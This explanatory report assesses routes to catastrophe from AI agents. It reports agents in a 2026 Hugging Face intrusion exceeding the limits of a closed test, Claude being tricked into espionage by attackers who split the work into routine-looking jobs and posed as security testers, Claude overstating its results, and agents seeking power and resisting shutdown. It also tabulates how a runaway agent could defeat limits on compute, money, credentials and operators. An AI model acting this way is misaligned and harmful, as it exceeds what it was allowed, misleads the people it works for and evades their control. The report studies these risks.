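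Agents are also getting more access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* classified over 1,000 finance-related MCP servers and found that a growing share of new ones between December 2024 and July 2025 could carry out transactions. It counted public listings, so the result doesn't show how many people used the servers. In February 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues) said that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own, because such an agent could empty a bank account. By the autumn of 2026, Muse, Dots and Duet could all make purchases, though usually only with the owner's consent.

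Mistakes are more dangerous in running a power station than in shopping, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Even where mistakes do little harm, many people can adopt AI without using it much. They cite a 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

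However, slow adoption protects an organisation only from agents that need its permission. Hugging Face never gave OpenAI's agents access to its servers.

The oversight premise is true of human review. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the Hugging Face intrusion only after the victim had disclosed it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every action rarely works, because the person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins. But they say engineers have many other ways to control a system. A *fail-safe* puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions, a *circuit breaker* stops it when it passes a set limit, and *least privilege* gives each program only the access its task requires. The argument for catastrophe therefore holds only if these controls fail too.

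The best-known precedent for containment is the Morris worm, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares with the Hugging Face intrusion. In November 1988, a Cornell student released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Administrators at several universities, most of them strangers to each other, analysed the program overnight and improvised a defence. The worm spread faster than they could contain it, but it didn't cause a catastrophe.

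Whether such a program dies out depends on what epidemiologists call *R*, which here is the average number of new machines that each infected machine infects before someone cleans it. If *R* is below 1, a single infection leads to 1 / (1 − *R*) infections in total, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *R* is 2, the tenth round alone brings 1,024 new infections. Defenders lower *R* by disconnecting machines, cancelling logins and repairing the weakness the program uses. Repairs stopped the Morris worm because it had a fixed set of methods, but an agent could look for a new weakness after defenders had repaired the old one.

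Containment is still the weakest premise. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on dozens of its servers. Both incidents were far smaller than the Morris worm, which reached 6,000 machines. But those agents weren't trying to spread, so we can't tell from these low numbers what would happen if someone built agents to do so. Dean Ball, a vice president at OpenAI, finds that possibility more troubling than the Hugging Face intrusion, because attackers would give their agents many advantages that OpenAI's didn't have.

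### Misuse: the GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that relied on Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

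The attackers built a harness that split each attack into small jobs for sub-agents, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. Each job looked routine on its own, and the wider plan wasn't visible to Claude. The harness tracked the attack, assigned the next job, and used ordinary hacking tools connected through MCP.

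Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and the attackers divided the work:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Scanned the target, found a weakness, and wrote and tested an attack (1–4 hours) | Read the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Stealing data | Logged in with stolen credentials, copied a database and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | Read the findings and approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

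People also chose the targets and decided when Claude could use stolen logins to get further into a network. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain exactly what it counted. In the two examples, people accounted for 1% to 14% of the working time but made all the most important decisions. The campaign was therefore highly automated between approvals, but it wasn't a loop that ran autonomously from start to finish.

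These approvals did nothing to protect the victims, because the attackers gave them. They also took little time. If the examples are typical, each target needs 7 to 30 minutes of human attention, so one person could handle 16 to 68 targets in an eight-hour day.

In practice the number would be lower, because Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

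Many security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the group used (digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*). According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, others thought Anthropic had understated how much humans did, perhaps as marketing. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also reported doubts about the 90% figure.

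These are good reasons not to rely on the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic named no victims, and only Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude. But a company gains little by inventing an attack that its own product helped carry out, and its admission that Claude made things up doesn't read like advertising. In 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, which makes a high degree of automation more believable but doesn't confirm the figure for 2025, when models were weaker.

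Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days and warned affected organisations. It has continued to find misuse. A catalogue entry for its September 2026 report on misuse lists 37 code names like GTG-1002 but doesn't show how many of those groups ran agents with little supervision.

Spying on a handful of organisations isn't a catastrophe, but someone could use the same method to destroy systems. Misuse is the easiest of the three routes to a catastrophe, because a person supplies the motive, the money and the computers.

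### Loss of control: can an agent keep itself running?

An agent is out of control if it keeps running against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. An agent can't finish a task after someone has switched it off, and more resources make most tasks easier. It can therefore come to seek power and try to stay on, even if its goal is harmless in itself.

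Training can also give an agent the wrong goal, one that leads to good behaviour in training but bad behaviour later. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. For example, the invoice agent might have learned to pay every bill when its owner wanted it to pay only the valid ones, and nobody would notice the difference until the first dispute.

An agent that resisted being switched off would need somewhere else to run. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the skills this would take, including passing financial services' identity checks, buying computing power, and copying a model onto new machines. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

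The tests are simplified, and AISI says that models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6<sup>4</sup> ≈ 13%. The models AISI tested were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The 13% would fall if the agent did worse at these later stages, and rise if it could retry after failing.

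AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025 and found no evidence that any had tried to copy itself without being told to. The models of 2026 are much better at hacking, so they would probably score higher on these tests. In the incidents of 2026, agents did ignore limits, but mostly to finish a task rather than to keep themselves running.

### What would a runaway loop need?

A runaway agent would need computing power, money, credentials and an operator who can't or won't switch it off.

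| Need | What limits the agent | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Powerful models need expensive hardware, and cloud companies can cut off a customer | The agent takes over machines and their owner doesn't notice |
| Money | Payment companies check who their customers are | The agent steals money, deceives the checks or persuades a person to pay |
| Credentials | Owners can cancel tokens and passwords | The agent steals new ones faster than owners cancel the old ones |
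| An operator who leaves it running | The operator can end the program | The operator doesn't know about it, profits from it or depends on it |

These limits are much stronger when a company hosts the model. An agent could copy its harness to another computer fairly easily, because a harness is an ordinary program. But the copy would do nothing without a model, so it would have to keep sending requests to the company, which can block them. This control let Anthropic shut GTG-1002 out of Claude, although the group could then have switched to another model.

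An agent could escape this control only by stealing the model or using one that anyone can download. AISI cites outside estimates that the best open-source models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a skill that appears in a hosted model will be available within a year in a model that no company can switch off. Running that model would still require suitable hardware, electricity and an internet connection, which hosting companies and law enforcement could shut down.

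The 2026 incidents tested some of these limits. Mythos 5 couldn't open an account without a phone number and looked for money to pay for one, so even a simple identity check slowed it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, which had far more computing power than an agent could easily buy. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point during the attack but noticed it too late, so its off-switch was of little use without good monitoring.

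### Systemic failure: many ordinary agents at once

A catastrophe could also happen without an attacker or a disobedient agent. In a systemic failure, many ordinary agents make the same mistake or react to each other, and the combined effect is much worse than any one failure. Agents built on the same model tend to share errors, so a faulty update could affect all of them at once.

Suppose that 200,000 firms use the same invoice agent, and an update makes it overpay by €500 a day at each firm. No payment exceeds €1,000, the threshold above which the agent must ask the owner for approval, so the firms lose €100 million in one day without any owner being asked. Each owner sees only a small error, but a bank that handles many of the payments could detect the pattern and pause them. Protection against this kind of failure therefore has to work across many users as well as for each one.

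Financial markets already have protection of this sort. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered the same afternoon, and automated high-speed trading is thought to have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new circuit breakers that followed as an example of how regulators can adapt. But the regulators adapted after the crash, and in a power grid or a hospital system the first failure could kill people.

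Mitchell and colleagues use a false alarm in 1980 to argue for human judgement. American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews prepared for war. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human control, although the comparison might not have revealed the error if the systems had shared the fault.

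Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They see this mainly as a problem of one company having too much power, and recommend decentralisation. Having many suppliers would help, but less so if their models make similar mistakes.

There is less direct evidence for this route than for misuse or loss of control, because agents don't yet run many essential services. This route also depends the most on how quickly organisations adopt agents. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, there will be time to find shared faults while the stakes are still low.

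### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. When developers write all the code an agent can use, they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that can write new code can open security holes that they didn't foresee. The researchers see "no clear benefit" in this freedom and prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

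The paper's definition of full autonomy depends on whether an agent is limited to the tools its developer gave it, not on who approves its actions. The invoice agent is limited in this way, so it isn't fully autonomous even if it pays every bill unsupervised. Coding agents are closer to full autonomy, and they have become far more useful since the paper came out in February 2025. McKinsey's survey found that many organisations now skip buying some software because coding agents can build it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "no clear benefit".

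Mitchell and colleagues could answer that most coding agents aren't fully autonomous, because they work inside a sandbox and their users can stop them. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also supposed to stay inside a closed test. A system designed to be semi-autonomous can therefore exceed its limits, which strengthens the paper's warning but makes its proposed line harder to enforce. Mitchell and all three colleagues worked at Hugging Face when they published the paper, 17 months before the intrusion.

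Bengio and colleagues want to develop powerful AI that isn't an agent. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would have one part that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. Scientists could use it to design experiments. Companies could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

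A guardrail's risk limit has to get stricter as agents take more actions. If the guardrail allows actions with up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm, a million actions at that limit would cause serious harm ten times on average. The guardrail would have to estimate tiny probabilities accurately, even for events that have never happened.

A more basic objection is that people can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent. A programmer could write a loop that asks the system which action would most likely achieve a goal, carries it out and asks again. The Scientist AI's safeguards might make it refuse, but someone with their own copy could try to remove them. The Scientist AI is also still a research plan, while companies are already selling agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that the *precautionary principle* applies anyway, meaning that when a harm would be extreme and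 nobody knows how likely it is, developers should assess the risk before taking it.

The guardrail idea looks better after the events of 2026. Companies already use a second model to check an agent's actions, but it is usually a language model with similar weaknesses. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have accepted the agent's claim that it was in a simulation. A checker trained to weigh evidence independently, as Bengio and colleagues propose, might have rejected that claim, though nobody has shown this in practice.

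Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean the true risk may be zero. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important. They think ordinary engineering and stronger defences around vulnerable systems can keep AI under control.

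The events of 2026 support part of this view. After the intrusions, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and changed their tests, much as the paperclip example predicts. GTG-1002 also fits their argument that a model often can't recognise misuse, because each step looks harmless without the context. They conclude that defenders need powerful models too. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself during an attack and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had made the American companies restrict their models' hacking abilities.

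But the robot example depends on early failures being small and happening where they can't do much harm. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during safety tests and still harmed other companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was not an obscure prototype. A more capable model could do much more harm in its first serious failure, before its developers could learn from it.

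People have drawn different lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames poor management more than new abilities. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the intrusion was bound to happen eventually and exposed a blind spot in AI policy (*The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation considers such accidents inevitable in complex systems and even useful, because they reveal weaknesses before a deliberate attack does.

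An accident is useful only if someone acts on it, and this can take years. The Morris worm led to a national computer emergency team, which started with four part-time workers. A wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to develop. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts there will be that much time to prepare for agents.
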